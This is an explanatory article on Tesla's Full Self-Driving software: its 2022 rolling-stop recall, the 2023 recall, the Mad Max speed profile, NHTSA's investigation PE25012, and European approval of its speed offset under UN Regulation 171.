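The recall report's first condition for the rolling-stop function is a profile setting, but the named profiles came a year after the function, and Tesla did not explain how owners enabled it in between. Not Tesla App's *FSD v10.3 Release Notes* reproduces the 10.3 notes, which describe profiles that let drivers "control behaviors like rolling stops". That wording is consistent with cars having made rolling stops before owners could control this, but it does not prove that they did.

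The on-screen wording was also vague. It gave no speed or conditions and did not mention stop signs, so The Verge's reporter could not tell whether Tesla meant stop signs. Streetsblog SF's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* (2022) recounts that some Tesla fans argued "rolling stops" probably referred to optional stops, such as when leaving a driveway. By the time the recall report settled the question, the function had been in use for fifteen months.

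### From a news story to a recall

The function probably escaped notice for so long because few people had it. About 2,000 owners were testing FSD Beta in the third quarter of 2021, and nearly 60,000 by January 2022, according to the Associated Press reporter Tom Krisher. The Verge published its article on 9 January 2022, and Twitter users began sending the matter to NHTSA. After that it moved quickly:

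| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Tesla and NHTSA meet to discuss the function |
| 19 January | They meet again |
| 20 January | Tesla decides on a recall |
| 27 January | Tesla files the recall report |
| 1 February | The recall becomes public |
| Early February | Tesla starts sending out the software that disables the function |

Reuters reported that attention on social media had prompted NHTSA's questions. No crash had brought the function to the agency's notice. Even Streetsblog SF, which wanted a recall, wrote on 12 January, two days after the first meeting, that the assertive mode was unlikely to lead to one any time soon.

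Owners only had to install the update. Tesla disabled rolling stops "in all FSD Profiles", according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla starts disabling FSD Beta's "rolling stop" feature with V10.10 update*. Tesla kept the profiles, so an owner could still choose a shorter following distance and more lane changes.

### Was a rolling stop at 5.6 mph dangerous?

When a Tesla enthusiast posted that the rolling stops were "by design! not a mistake" and made the ride more comfortable, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Indeed, there were no safety issues" (The Next Web, 2022). He added that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. The 5.6 mph in the recall report is much faster, but it was the maximum, so the two figures could both be right. The report contains no figures on how fast the cars usually went.

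Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, defended the function more fully in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022) and the discussion below it, arguing that rolling stops at deserted junctions are safe. He said many countries with better safety records than America's hardly use stop signs. They use yield signs and roundabouts, where drivers don't have to stop if the way is clear. He added that a car at this speed can stop in 1.1 feet (about 34 cm). Templeton conceded that many users hadn't known their cars could roll through stop signs, but he thought FSD did far more dangerous things by mistake.

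The stopping distance is right for hard braking on a dry road, but it leaves out the time before anyone brakes. If the software misses a pedestrian and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, a car moving at 5.6 mph covers 3.8 metres before braking and about 40 cm more while braking. The total of about 4.2 metres is roughly the width of a pedestrian crossing. At Musk's 2 mph, the total is 1.4 metres, so it matters a good deal which speed was typical.

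Philip Koopman, who works on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objected mainly to the reliance on detection. He told Krisher that four-way stops often protect children where there is no crossing guard, and that Tesla's software could easily misidentify objects. He asked what would happen if FSD classified a child crossing the street as not "relevant". He also told Streetsblog SF that a car cannot see a person about to step out from behind a bush, and that Tesla already knew its beta software had defects.

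Templeton's answer was that a total failure of perception would be dangerous anywhere, not just at stop signs. That is true, but a stop sign is one of the few places where the law requires a driver to halt even when nobody seems to be there. If the software has missed someone, the halt gives it another second or two to detect them and gives the supervising driver time to brake. The rolling stop removed that protection when the software classified the junction as empty, including when someone was there.

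The comparison with yield signs has a similar weakness. A pedestrian at an all-way stop may step out because an approaching car is supposed to stop, whereas everyone knows that a car approaching a yield sign or a roundabout might not. Koopman, too, said that passing a stop sign at 5.6 mph amounts to treating it as a yield sign, but he meant it as a criticism.

Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries, warranty claims or field reports connected with the function, and Teslarati took this as support for the view that the conditions were fairly conservative. It is some evidence for that view, but its strength is hard to judge because Tesla did not state how many rolling stops its cars had made. When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If each of the 53,822 cars had rolled through 50 stop signs, the total would be 2.7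 million, and a record without a crash would be compatible with a rate of one crash per 900,000 rolling stops. At 1,000 rolling stops per car per year, that rate would mean about 60 crashes a year across the fleet, though the real figure might well have been zero. The evidence is also limited because most of these owners had had FSD for only a few months, and Tesla may never have heard about a light bump at walking pace.

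None of this shows how a rolling Tesla compared with the human drivers around it, many of whom also roll through stop signs. Tesla wrote in the recall report only that entering an all-way stop without a complete stop "may increase the risk of collision", and did not estimate the increase.

### How can intended behaviour be a defect?

The rolling stop worked as Tesla intended, but it could still count as a defect. NHTSA told reporters that federal law bans the sale of vehicles with defects that pose unreasonable safety risks, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe".

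NHTSA had set out most of the reasoning six years earlier, in guidance on automated safety technologies. It explained that a recall requires a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety (NHTSA, 2016). The statute defines "defect" broadly, and the courts have held that the term includes design defects. NHTSA also counts software, including later updates, as vehicle equipment.

The agency usually shows that a part is defective by pointing to a significant number of failures in normal use. It doesn't need to when it knows the engineering cause of the hazard, and for software, according to the guidance, a defect then exists even if there have been no failures. The cause of the rolling stop was already known, because Tesla had listed the conditions under which its software would go through a stop sign without stopping.

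The lack of crashes did not protect Tesla because the test for unreasonable risk concerns future harm. NHTSA has to show that the defect is likely to contribute to a "non-negligible" number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. Very few may be enough if the hazard is severe. In a 1977 case about General Motors carburettors that could cause engine fires, a federal appeals court held that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonably large, because the law is meant to prevent serious injuries before they happen.

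Court rulings limit how far Tesla could have argued that a supervising driver was always there to brake. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, the same court found that the law protects more than "careful drivers who fastidiously observed speed limits". A vehicle can be defective if it fails because of careless use that the maker could have foreseen. It seems quite foreseeable that a driver would trust the car at a quiet junction and look away for a moment.

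The precedents don't fit the rolling stop perfectly, though. Anyone would call a broken wheel or an engine fire a failure, and a fire is far more dangerous than a car moving at 5.6 mph. To win in court, NHTSA would have had to show that a function working as designed, at low speed and only under seven conditions, would cause more than a negligible number of crashes. It might have succeeded. A spokesman for the state highway safety offices told Krisher that he knew of no state that allows rolling stops, which would have helped NHTSA's case because breaking such a common rule suggests danger. But the violation alone would not have been enough, because NHTSA does not enforce state traffic law.

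Templeton doubted that NHTSA had this power and called the question unsettled. He observed that the agency has never refused to allow a car because it can go 100 mph or because its cruise control can be set that high. Every ordinary car will drive through a stop sign unless the driver brakes. Tesla's car braked for the sign by itself, but NHTSA objected that it did not come to a complete stop.

This is the best argument against the recall, and it shows how much American law tolerates in ordinary cars. But someone who sets cruise control to 100 has knowingly chosen that speed. An owner who picked Average had at most agreed to rolling stops in general, and the software decided at each junction whether to make one. Drivers also have to look at the junction when they take a car through a stop sign themselves, but they may not be looking if the car has stopped properly at the last 20 signs.

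No court considered the rolling-stop setting or its recall. Tesla recorded its decision as voluntary, and *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, its page for American and Canadian owners, describes the recall as "proactively issued". That description is generous, because Tesla had already met with the regulator twice. If Tesla had refused, NHTSA could have ordered a recall and Tesla could have challenged the order, but switching off one minor function was much cheaper than fighting over it.

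The filing still had legal force. In its letter acknowledging the recall, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), NHTSA reminded Tesla that a maker that has reported a safety defect may not sell a vehicle with that defect until it has applied the remedy. Tesla therefore could not keep the function for new customers. The case also shows that NHTSA was willing to treat an optional feature that deliberately broke traffic law as a safety defect, and could get it removed within weeks. Alain Kornhauser, who works on automated vehicles at Princeton University, told the Associated Press, in a version of its story carried by WHDH, that the agency could be effective "even if Tesla should have been more responsible in the first place".

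The recall does not show that every setting that breaks a traffic law is a defect. NHTSA did not publish a threshold for acceptable risk, and Tesla's concession does not bind other carmakers. The recall also left Tesla's reasons for building the function unexplained. In a U.S. Senate (2022) letter of 8 February, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey asked Musk who had approved it, what alternatives Tesla had considered, and whether any other feature let drivers direct the car to disobey traffic laws. Tesla's next large recall involved one such feature, the speed offset.

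### The February 2023 recall

A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 American vehicles that had FSD Beta or were waiting to install it. NHTSA had tested the software as part of a wider investigation, and on 25 January 2023 the agency told Tesla about its concerns in four situations and asked for a recall. Tesla agreed on 7 February "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023).

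Tesla and NHTSA described the four situations rather differently. Tesla's descriptions below come from that filing, and NHTSA's from Krisher (2023), in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*:

| Situation | Tesla's description | NHTSA's description |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow lights | Going through certain junctions on a "stale" yellow, one that has been showing for some time | Going through on yellow without proper caution |
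| Stop signs | The "perceived duration of the vehicle's static position", especially at empty junctions | Failing to come to a complete stop |
| Speed | Adjusting speed in certain variable speed zones, based on detected signs "and/or the vehicle's speed offset setting that is adjusted by the driver" | Responding insufficiently to changes in the limit, or not adequately accounting for "the driver's adjustment of the vehicle's speed to exceed posted speed limits" |
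| Turn-only lanes | Changing out of certain turn-only lanes to continue straight on | Going straight through a junction from a turn-only lane |

The entry on speed matters most for driving profiles, but it is vague. Tesla mentioned the offset but, unlike NHTSA, did not say that it can take the car over the limit. NHTSA's objection that the software was "not adequately accounting for" the driver's adjustment may refer to how the software carried an offset from one speed zone into the next. A driver who sets a margin of 10 mph on a 65 mph road may not want it on a 25 mph street, where it is a far larger share of the limit. The objection may instead refer to any offset that took the car above the limit. NHTSA also warned that software raises the risk of a crash if it "allows a vehicle to exceed speed limits" in an unlawful or unpredictable way, which suggests the second, broader reading.

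In its 2022 recall, Tesla promised to disable the rolling-stop function, and anyone could check whether it had. In its 2023 recall, it promised an update that "will improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers", but didn't say what would change at stop signs or whether the speed offset would work differently. The offset seems to have remained after the recall, since Tesla's 2026 release notes still refer to it.

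Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon, doubted that an update could fix all the problems, because cameras miss things. He told Krisher that Tesla would have fixed them long ago if it could have. His doubt applies best to driving mistakes, such as going straight from a turn-only lane. The speed offset was a design choice, which Tesla could have removed or capped as easily as it had removed the rolling stop.

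There was again little evidence of harm. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, and knew of no injuries or deaths. The earliest claim dated from May 2019, over a year before the first release of FSD Beta, so that claim may have had little to do with the software. NHTSA nevertheless concluded that the software posed an unreasonable safety risk because it did not follow traffic laws closely enough, as Michigan Public (2023) reported. This went further than anything the agency had published about the rolling stop, because it based the risk directly on the breaches of traffic law. Because Tesla again agreed to a recall, no court tested the reasoning.

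The two sides also disagreed about the word "voluntary". Tesla used it in its filing, while NHTSA stated that Tesla had launched the recall "as required by law". Both descriptions can be accurate. NHTSA had requested the recall without ordering it, but the law requires a maker that decides its vehicles have a safety defect to remedy it. Musk objected to the word "recall" too, calling it "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for a software update.

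Tesla had a different problem with stop signs in August 2023, when Musk demonstrated FSD version 12, which had learned to drive from recordings of people. According to InsideEVs, Ashok Elluswamy cited Tesla's own data during the drive and said that only 0.5% of human drivers fully stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted. At one junction on the drive, the car slowed for the stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping.

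## How did faster modes return in the United States, and what has NHTSA asked?

Tesla still offered faster driving profiles after the recalls of 2022 and 2023. The fastest, Mad Max, takes its name from an option that Tesla first offered in 2018, before FSD was available, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. The original Mad Max was the highest level of a setting that controlled how readily the car changed lanes to gain speed. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* says that Tesla removed it after a public outcry. If so, Tesla must have restored it, because in October 2021 Not a Tesla App mentioned it alongside "mild" and "average" as a setting its readers would already know.

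Musk defended the idea at Tesla's Autonomy Day in 2019. Jalopnik quotes him as saying that merging more aggressively would bring "a slight chance of a fender bender", that drivers could choose whether to accept that risk, and that there was no other way to get through Los Angeles traffic. He was talking only about gaps in traffic, whereas the 2025 Mad Max mode also raises the car's maximum speed.

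### From an exact margin to a named profile

Until version 14 of FSD, drivers set driving style and speed separately. A copy of Tesla's manual from April 2025 lists three profiles for style (Chill, Standard and Hurry) and a Max Speed Offset, which the driver set as a percentage above the detected limit. Someone who disliked lane changes but was happy to drive at 70 mph in a 65 mph zone could pick Chill and an offset of 8%. The profiles at first worked only on highways. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD update makes speed profiles available on more roads* reports that Tesla extended them in 2024 to any road with a limit of 50 mph or more.

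Version 14 merged the two controls in October 2025. The release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* reproduces, introduce Sloth and Mad Max at either end of the range and give the profile "a stronger impact on behavior". The profile now determines the maximum speed as well as the style, and drivers can no longer set a percentage. Between them, the release notes and a May 2026 copy of Tesla's American manual promise the following:

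| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | Nothing specific | Slower lanes, minimal changes |
| Standard | "Normal", adjusted to the flow of traffic | Nothing specific |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent changes than Hurry |

Sloth is the only profile whose speed Tesla describes in relation to the speed limit. An owner can work out that Mad Max is faster than Hurry, and Hurry presumably faster than Standard, but Standard's speed depends on the traffic. Tesla gives no speed in mph for any profile. It writes in the release notes that FSD's speed "may differ from the speed limit", which is the closest it comes to saying that the faster profiles exceed the limit.

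No profile is sure to suit a driver who wants to obey the speed limit but overtake normally. Sloth keeps to a lawful speed, but it also chooses lanes cautiously. Under the old controls, the driver could presumably have had both by using Hurry with an offset of zero.

Some cars still have the Max Speed Offset. In August 2026, Tesla's Mexican manual for Model S cars from 2012 to 2020 described it alongside Chill, Standard and Hurry, probably because those cars run older software.

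Tesla made the default profile for new owners more cautious in January 2026. They now start in Sloth, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026), whereas the April 2025 manual listed Standard as the default. Tesla also defined all five profiles in the manual for the first time. By August, at least in a Mexican edition, the manual described Sloth as driving "at or below" the limit instead of under it. The new default should make driving more cautious for owners who never open the settings menu. But the car keeps the last profile the driver chose, so someone who tries Mad Max once will find it still selected on the next trip.

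The speed behind each name can also change with a software update, whereas an offset of 10% stays at 10% until the driver changes it. A Teslarati writer found that in version 14.2.1 Hurry seemed to stop at 10 mph over the limit. He complained that this held up freeway traffic, while Mad Max was "sort of over the top", and he found the profiles much improved in the next release, 14.2.1.25. These are one driver's impressions, but if he is right, an owner who had learned that Hurry meant 10 mph over the limit had to relearn what it meant a few weeks later.

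Many owners want the old maximum speed control back. In August 2026, Elluswamy replied that "Max speed control is an anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common solution that causes more trouble than it solves. Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* (2026) reports that he said Tesla is instead working on learning each user's "implied preferences".

This approach has some merit, because a fixed margin suits some roads better than others and carries over any error in the detected limit. One Australian owner named incorrect speed zones as his main reason for taking over from FSD. But a car that infers its driver's wishes could learn to speed from someone who habitually presses the accelerator, and that driver would still be responsible for the speed without having chosen a number. Elluswamy did not say in the post which signals the software would learn from, or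 whether the speed limit would restrict what it could learn.

### What NHTSA did about Mad Max

Tesla released Mad Max in mid-October 2025 with version 14.1.2, first to drivers in its early-access programme, according to Teslarati's *Tesla launches ‘Mad Max’ Full Self-Driving Speed Profile, its fastest yet*. Elluswamy had announced it as a "much-awaited feature". Tesla then reposted a social media post that praised how the car wove through traffic and ended, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you."

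Reports of speeding followed within days. Jalopnik, citing the electric-car site Electrek, described Teslas on FSD driving at least 15 mph over the limit and failing to stop at stop signs. These are anecdotes, with no logs and no count of the drives without such behavior. In January 2026, Teslarati offered an anecdote of the opposite, posting that Mad Max was doing 32 mph in a 35 mph zone while the traffic ahead pulled away.

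The stop-sign reports don't show that Tesla designed Mad Max to drive through stop signs. Tesla's descriptions of the mode cover only speed and lane changes, and FSD can also fail to stop by mistake. If the reports did show a design choice, they would be the more serious ones, because Tesla had promised in 2022 to disable rolling stops in every profile.

On 24 October, NHTSA said it was "in contact with the manufacturer to gather additional information" (Shepardson, 2025, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*). It added that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws. The Washington Post had already reported the agency's interest.

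Several outlets reported this as an investigation of Mad Max. Jalopnik claimed in its headline that the mode "immediately" triggered one, and Engadget conflated the inquiry with an existing investigation of FSD. NHTSA had opened that investigation on 7 October, before Mad Max came out, so the mode cannot have triggered it. A formal defect investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation, for which the agency assigns a case number and publishes an opening document. NHTSA does not appear to have done either for Mad Max.

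An informal inquiry can still have consequences. In 2022, two meetings with NHTSA were enough to get Tesla to end the rolling stop. This time, neither Tesla nor NHTSA seems to have published Tesla's answers, and Mad Max mode is still in the cars more than thirteen months later.

### The investigation of red lights and wrong-way driving

The investigation that NHTSA did open is PE25012. NHTSA's opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), estimates that the investigation covers 2,882,566 vehicles, which is every Tesla equipped with the Beta or Supervised version of FSD. NHTSA started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

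Most of the reports describe two kinds of behaviour. In the first, the car enters a junction against a red light. Six of these cases were crashes that Tesla reported under a standing federal order on crashes involving automated systems, and four of the six caused injuries. At least some of the cars apparently stopped for the light and then set off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to NHTSA that the problem was repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem at that junction.

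In the second kind, the car enters lanes meant for oncoming traffic, crosses a double yellow line, or tries to turn into a road the wrong way. A smaller group of reports involves cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane marked for going straight. NHTSA had objected to cars going straight from turn-only lanes in its request for the 2023 recall.

None of this looks like something an owner would choose from a menu. NHTSA also starts from the fact that FSD is a Level 2 system whose driver must obey traffic law. It says it will "therefore" focus on whether FSD does things so unexpectedly that they "forestall the driver's supervision". A driver with half a second to react to a lurch into the oncoming lane isn't really supervising. The agency says it may also consider other types of violation if evidence of them turns up.

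By December 2025, the count had risen to 80:

| Type of report | October | December |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to NHTSA | 44 | 62 |
| Crash reports under the standing order | 11 | 14 |
| Media reports | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 58 | 80 |

The increase is 38%, not the 60% that Electrek (2026) reported. Electrek also called the 80 reports documented violations, but many are unconfirmed complaints. Eighty reports among 2.88 million vehicles is about one for every 36,000, but that figure means little without knowing how many of those cars used FSD, how far they drove with it, and how many owners never complained.

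On 3 December, NHTSA asked for much of this in an 11-part letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Tesla must report monthly figures for how many vehicles had FSD and how many miles they drove with it on, which would let the agency calculate a rate. For every incident it knows of, Tesla must supply up to 33 details, including the software version and the time between the first alert and the violation. For each crash, it must also provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Failing to answer fully could cost Tesla up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

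NHTSA's letter doesn't mention speed profiles, Mad Max or speeding, even though the agency wrote it almost six weeks after confirming that it had contacted Tesla about the mode. NHTSA asks for the car's speed at the first alert, but the 33 details it requests don't include the driver's selected profile. The vehicle logs that Tesla must hand over may show it anyway.

The definition of the alleged defect is a little broader than NHTSA's individual questions. It covers responses to "traffic signals, signs, and/or lane markings" that may break traffic law, and that wording includes speed-limit signs. But NHTSA's examples are red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings. When it asks what the software perceived, it lists lane-use and wrong-way signs but not speed limits.

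Tesla was due to answer by 19 January 2026. According to CBT News, it asked for more time because it had to review thousands of records by hand. NHTSA moved the date for key answers to 23 February. In its memo on that extension, NHTSA (2026) recorded Tesla's estimate that it could process ten incidents a week for three of the most detailed requests. At that rate, 80 incidents would take eight weeks and 500 would take almost a year. Tesla asked for a second extension on 19 February, and NHTSA agreed the next day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records a third, granted on 4 March. All three extensions were partial, so Tesla still had to answer the remaining questions on time.

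That memo seems to be the latest public document in the case. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed PE25012 or upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can precede a recall. In March 2026 it upgraded a separate FSD investigation, into crashes in poor visibility, according to Electrek.

### Who gets the ticket?

In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, released a video of an officer stopping a Tesla for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver told him, "I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on," according to TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'*. The police wrote that whatever system the car has, "you are still legally responsible for operating your vehicle safely" (quoted in Richman (2026), *Man Gets Busted For Speeding*). Both outlets report that FSD was on, but the driver said Autopilot, Tesla's name for its simpler assistance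 system, so it isn't certain which one he was using.

*Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket*, by Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, describes a better-documented case from Quebec. Lambert was showing FSD to two friends in 2026 when police radar caught the car at 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, less than two minutes after he switched the system on. He got a ticket. His dashcam video shows that FSD was active and that he wasn't pressing the accelerator. It doesn't show which profile was in use, but he says it was Standard, the middle one of the five.

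Lambert accepts responsibility for the ticket. He objects to losing control over how far FSD exceeds the limit, not to the speeding itself. Before version 14, he would have allowed 15 km/h over the limit, and the car would have stopped accelerating at about 65 km/h.

Lambert had no way to keep FSD on at the speed he wanted. He could have scrolled to a calmer profile or touched the brake, but he finds Chill and Sloth too slow, and the brake switches FSD off. He now uses FSD less away from highways.

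It is hard to tell why the car drove at 78. It may have been following other traffic, although Lambert doesn't mention any, or it may have misread the limit as 70 and added a margin. Standard may also allow that speed on such a road. Lambert says other owners have the same trouble there, which suggests a recurring cause, such as wrong map data. Only Tesla can find out the cause, but it doesn't pay the fine, which is the same in each case.

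Some owners think Tesla should be liable when its software speeds. One told Elluswamy that if the company won't bring back the speed control, it needs to "start accepting liability for speeding tickets". A Teslarati writer who uses FSD for over 72% of his miles says he often worries about a ticket even in Standard mode.

### Why did Tesla have to withdraw the rolling stop but not Mad Max?

NHTSA has not explained why it got Tesla to withdraw the rolling stop but not Mad Max, a profile that reportedly exceeds the speed limit. It has said that it asked Tesla for information, that the driver is responsible, and that PE25012 may cover other kinds of violation. It has not said that Mad Max is safe or that speeding by design can't be a defect, and its warning about speed limits in the 2023 recall suggests that it can be.

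Jalopnik suspects that politics influenced what happened to Mad Max. Musk ran DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, in early 2025. According to Engadget, the programme dismissed NHTSA staff, including three people from a small team working on automated vehicles. Such cuts could well slow an agency down, but NHTSA has not stopped pursuing Tesla. It opened PE25012 after the cuts and has since moved its investigation of poor visibility to a more serious stage. Nobody has produced evidence that the cuts decided what happened to Mad Max.

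A more ordinary explanation would be that drivers can supervise a steady speed more easily than a rolling stop. That would fit PE25012's focus on unexpected behaviour. It fits Lambert's experience less well, because he was an expert user and his car still reached 28 km/h over the limit within two minutes.

The rolling stop was also easier to prove because its conditions were explicit. Tesla has published only comparisons between Mad Max and Hurry. To make the same case against Mad Max, NHTSA would need to know the maximum speed it allows on each kind of road, which NHTSA may have asked Tesla for in October 2025.

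Templeton defended the rolling stop by pointing to NHTSA's tolerance of ordinary cruise control. That comparison suited the old offset quite well, because the driver picked the number, but it suits the new profiles less well, because an owner who selects Hurry leaves the software to decide how much faster to go. Removing the offset therefore made Tesla's speeding more like the rolling stop, which it had to recall.

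If NHTSA considered only how severe a crash could be, it would have more reason to worry about speeding than about rolling stops, which happened at very low speeds. A car going 64 mph carries about twice the energy of the same car at 45 mph. The agency has begun to consider speeding as a possible defect in cars with no driver to hold responsible. In October 2026, it opened a review of a petition about driverless Teslas in school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

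## May a driver set the car to exceed the speed limit in Europe?

European Tesla owners can set FSD to drive above the speed limit. When the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved the system in April 2026, owners could choose a margin of up to 50% over the limit. In November the RDW approved a reduction to 10%. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit, argues that a UN regulation forbids any such margin. No court seems to have considered the question. EU member states may vote on 15 December on whether to allow the whole system across the Union.

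### Two ways over the limit

Tesla offers European drivers two functions that can take the car over the speed limit: the speed offset, which the driver sets as a percentage, and Contextual Max Speed. Tesla says Contextual Max Speed responds to visual cues around the car, and ETSC adds that these can include the speed of other vehicles, according to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*.

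A 50% offset let a driver set a maximum of 45 km/h in a 30 zone, 75 in a 50 zone, or 150 on a road with a limit of 100. When police in Quebec caught Lambert's Tesla at 78 in a 50 zone, 3 km/h above the maximum a European owner could have chosen, he complained that he had no way to hold the car to a lower speed.

UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* reports that the RDW explained the margin as a measure for safety and traffic flow. That makes sense when the car has misread a sign. If it mistakes a 50 zone for a 30 zone, a 50% offset lets it drive at 45 and roughly keep up with traffic. But drivers could also use the margin to speed when the car had read the sign correctly. In June, ETSC complained in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that drivers can set the system "by design" to help them exceed the limit.

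### What the RDW approved

Tesla needed the Article 39 exemption because FSD does not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, as Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026). That regulation covers "driver control assistance systems", the UN's term for Level 2 systems such as FSD.

The RDW stressed when it announced the approval that a car with FSD is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. It defended its work at more length after a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. The RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe by test cars with FSD, and compared them with data from recent Teslas without it. It concluded that FSD is at least as safe as other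 driver assistance systems because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly.

The RDW's explanation covers the system as a whole and gives no results for the speed offset. Strict driver monitoring could make FSD safer overall even if a 50% margin made it more dangerous. To judge the offset, the RDW would need to compare FSD with and without the margin. It may have done so, but it hasn't published the comparison.

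By the time of the explanation, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The RDW did not define a relevant incident or say how many of those kilometres drivers had covered with an offset. Zero incidents in 24 million km is compatible with a true rate of one every 8 million km, by the rule of thumb used earlier for rolling stops. The RDW is still collecting data and has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly.

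Ford used this route before Tesla. It obtained an Article 39 approval for its BlueCruise system, but only on certain motorways, as SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) notes in its account of ETSC's arguments. FSD works on far more kinds of road, including city streets with 30 km/h limits, where the offset also applies.

### What UN Regulation 171 allows

The UN regulation does not ban every form of speeding. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, carries the full text, and the rules on speed come to this:

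1. The system must try to determine the speed limit and must display it continuously.
2. The car's maximum speed comes either from the detected limit or from a speed that the driver sets.
3. If the car goes faster than the detected limit, the system must give at least a visual signal.
4. The system may not assist at speeds above the highest limit in the country.
5. If the car detects a new limit below its current maximum, the maximum must drop to the new limit automatically.
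6. The driver may not set a default offset above the detected limit.

A driver in a 50 zone may therefore set the car to 55, much as with ordinary cruise control. The car has to show a warning, but it doesn't have to block the setting.

The ban on offsets is in paragraph 5.3.7.4.9. Under it, the system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" that would make the car's current maximum speed "exceed the system-determined road speed limit". The following table shows how an offset differs from a speed that the driver sets once. The car leaves a 50 zone, passes through a 30 zone and enters another 50 zone, and the figures are its maximum speed in km/h:

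| Detected limit | Driver sets 55 once | 10% offset | 50% offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55 | 55 | 75 |
| 30 | 30 | 33 | 45 |
| 50 again | Depends on the maker | 55 | 75 |

A driver who sets the car to 55 chooses a speed for one road, and that setting stops applying at the next lower limit. The manufacturer must document what happens when the limit rises again and demonstrate it to the authority. An offset from the limit, by contrast, applies in every zone, including on roads the driver hasn't seen yet.

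In 2023, the UN working party that prepared the regulation discussed who should control the car's speed. OICA, the international association of carmakers, wanted to leave it to the driver, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, an archive of documents about vehicle rules. OICA argued that the system might misread a limit, that roads and signs have shortcomings, and that sometimes only the driver can decide. ETSC wanted systems to enforce the limit they had detected. It saw no justification for letting drivers set a higher speed, though it accepted that they could override the system by pressing the accelerator.

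According to a later passage on GlobalAutoRegs, the working party chose the first of two options and noted the positions of ETSC and Norway, while Sweden reserved its final view. The finished regulation lets drivers set a speed above the limit, so ETSC evidently did not get what it wanted. It now relies on the narrower ban on default offsets.

OICA's arguments support letting the driver set a speed for a particular road much better than they support an offset. A driver may well notice that the car has misread a sign and correct the speed. But an offset also raises the speed on roads where the driver has noticed nothing wrong.

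### What is a "default" offset?

ETSC set out its legal case on 29 September in a position paper and a press release, *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). ETSC argues that Tesla's function breaches the regulation because paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 forbids the driver from setting a default offset above the detected limit, and the function lets the driver set a percentage above that limit.

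This depends on what "default" means, which the rules on speed don't define. ETSC reads it as a standing instruction that the car follows on every road until someone changes it. It can also mean the value the car starts with. On the second reading, a driver who changes the value for one trip has departed from the default instead of setting it.

The 50% version was a default offset in both senses. The car applied the percentage to every limit it detected, and it apparently kept the driver's choice from one trip to the next, since Tesla had to add an automatic reset in November. It is hard to see how the function complied unless the exemption covered it.

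### Did the exemption cover the offset?

An Article 39 exemption frees Tesla only from the rules it covers. According to Auto.cz, ETSC maintains that the exemption did not cover the speed offset. If ETSC is right, the RDW had no exemption to rely on when it approved something that Regulation 171 forbids.

Outsiders can't easily check this. According to SicurAUTO.it, ETSC complains that the criteria and results of the RDW's tests are not public. The RDW replies that makers give it commercially sensitive information during type approval, so it cannot always discuss the substance. That is a fair reason to withhold test data or software details, but a weaker reason to withhold a list of the rules from which a car on public roads is exempt.

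The RDW has answered only in general terms, concluding that the system "meets the applicable requirements". It hasn't said whether it considered the ban on default offsets inapplicable, exempted Tesla from it, or read "default" more narrowly than ETSC does. Its point about safety and traffic flow is an argument for granting an exemption, but doesn't show that the RDW granted one.

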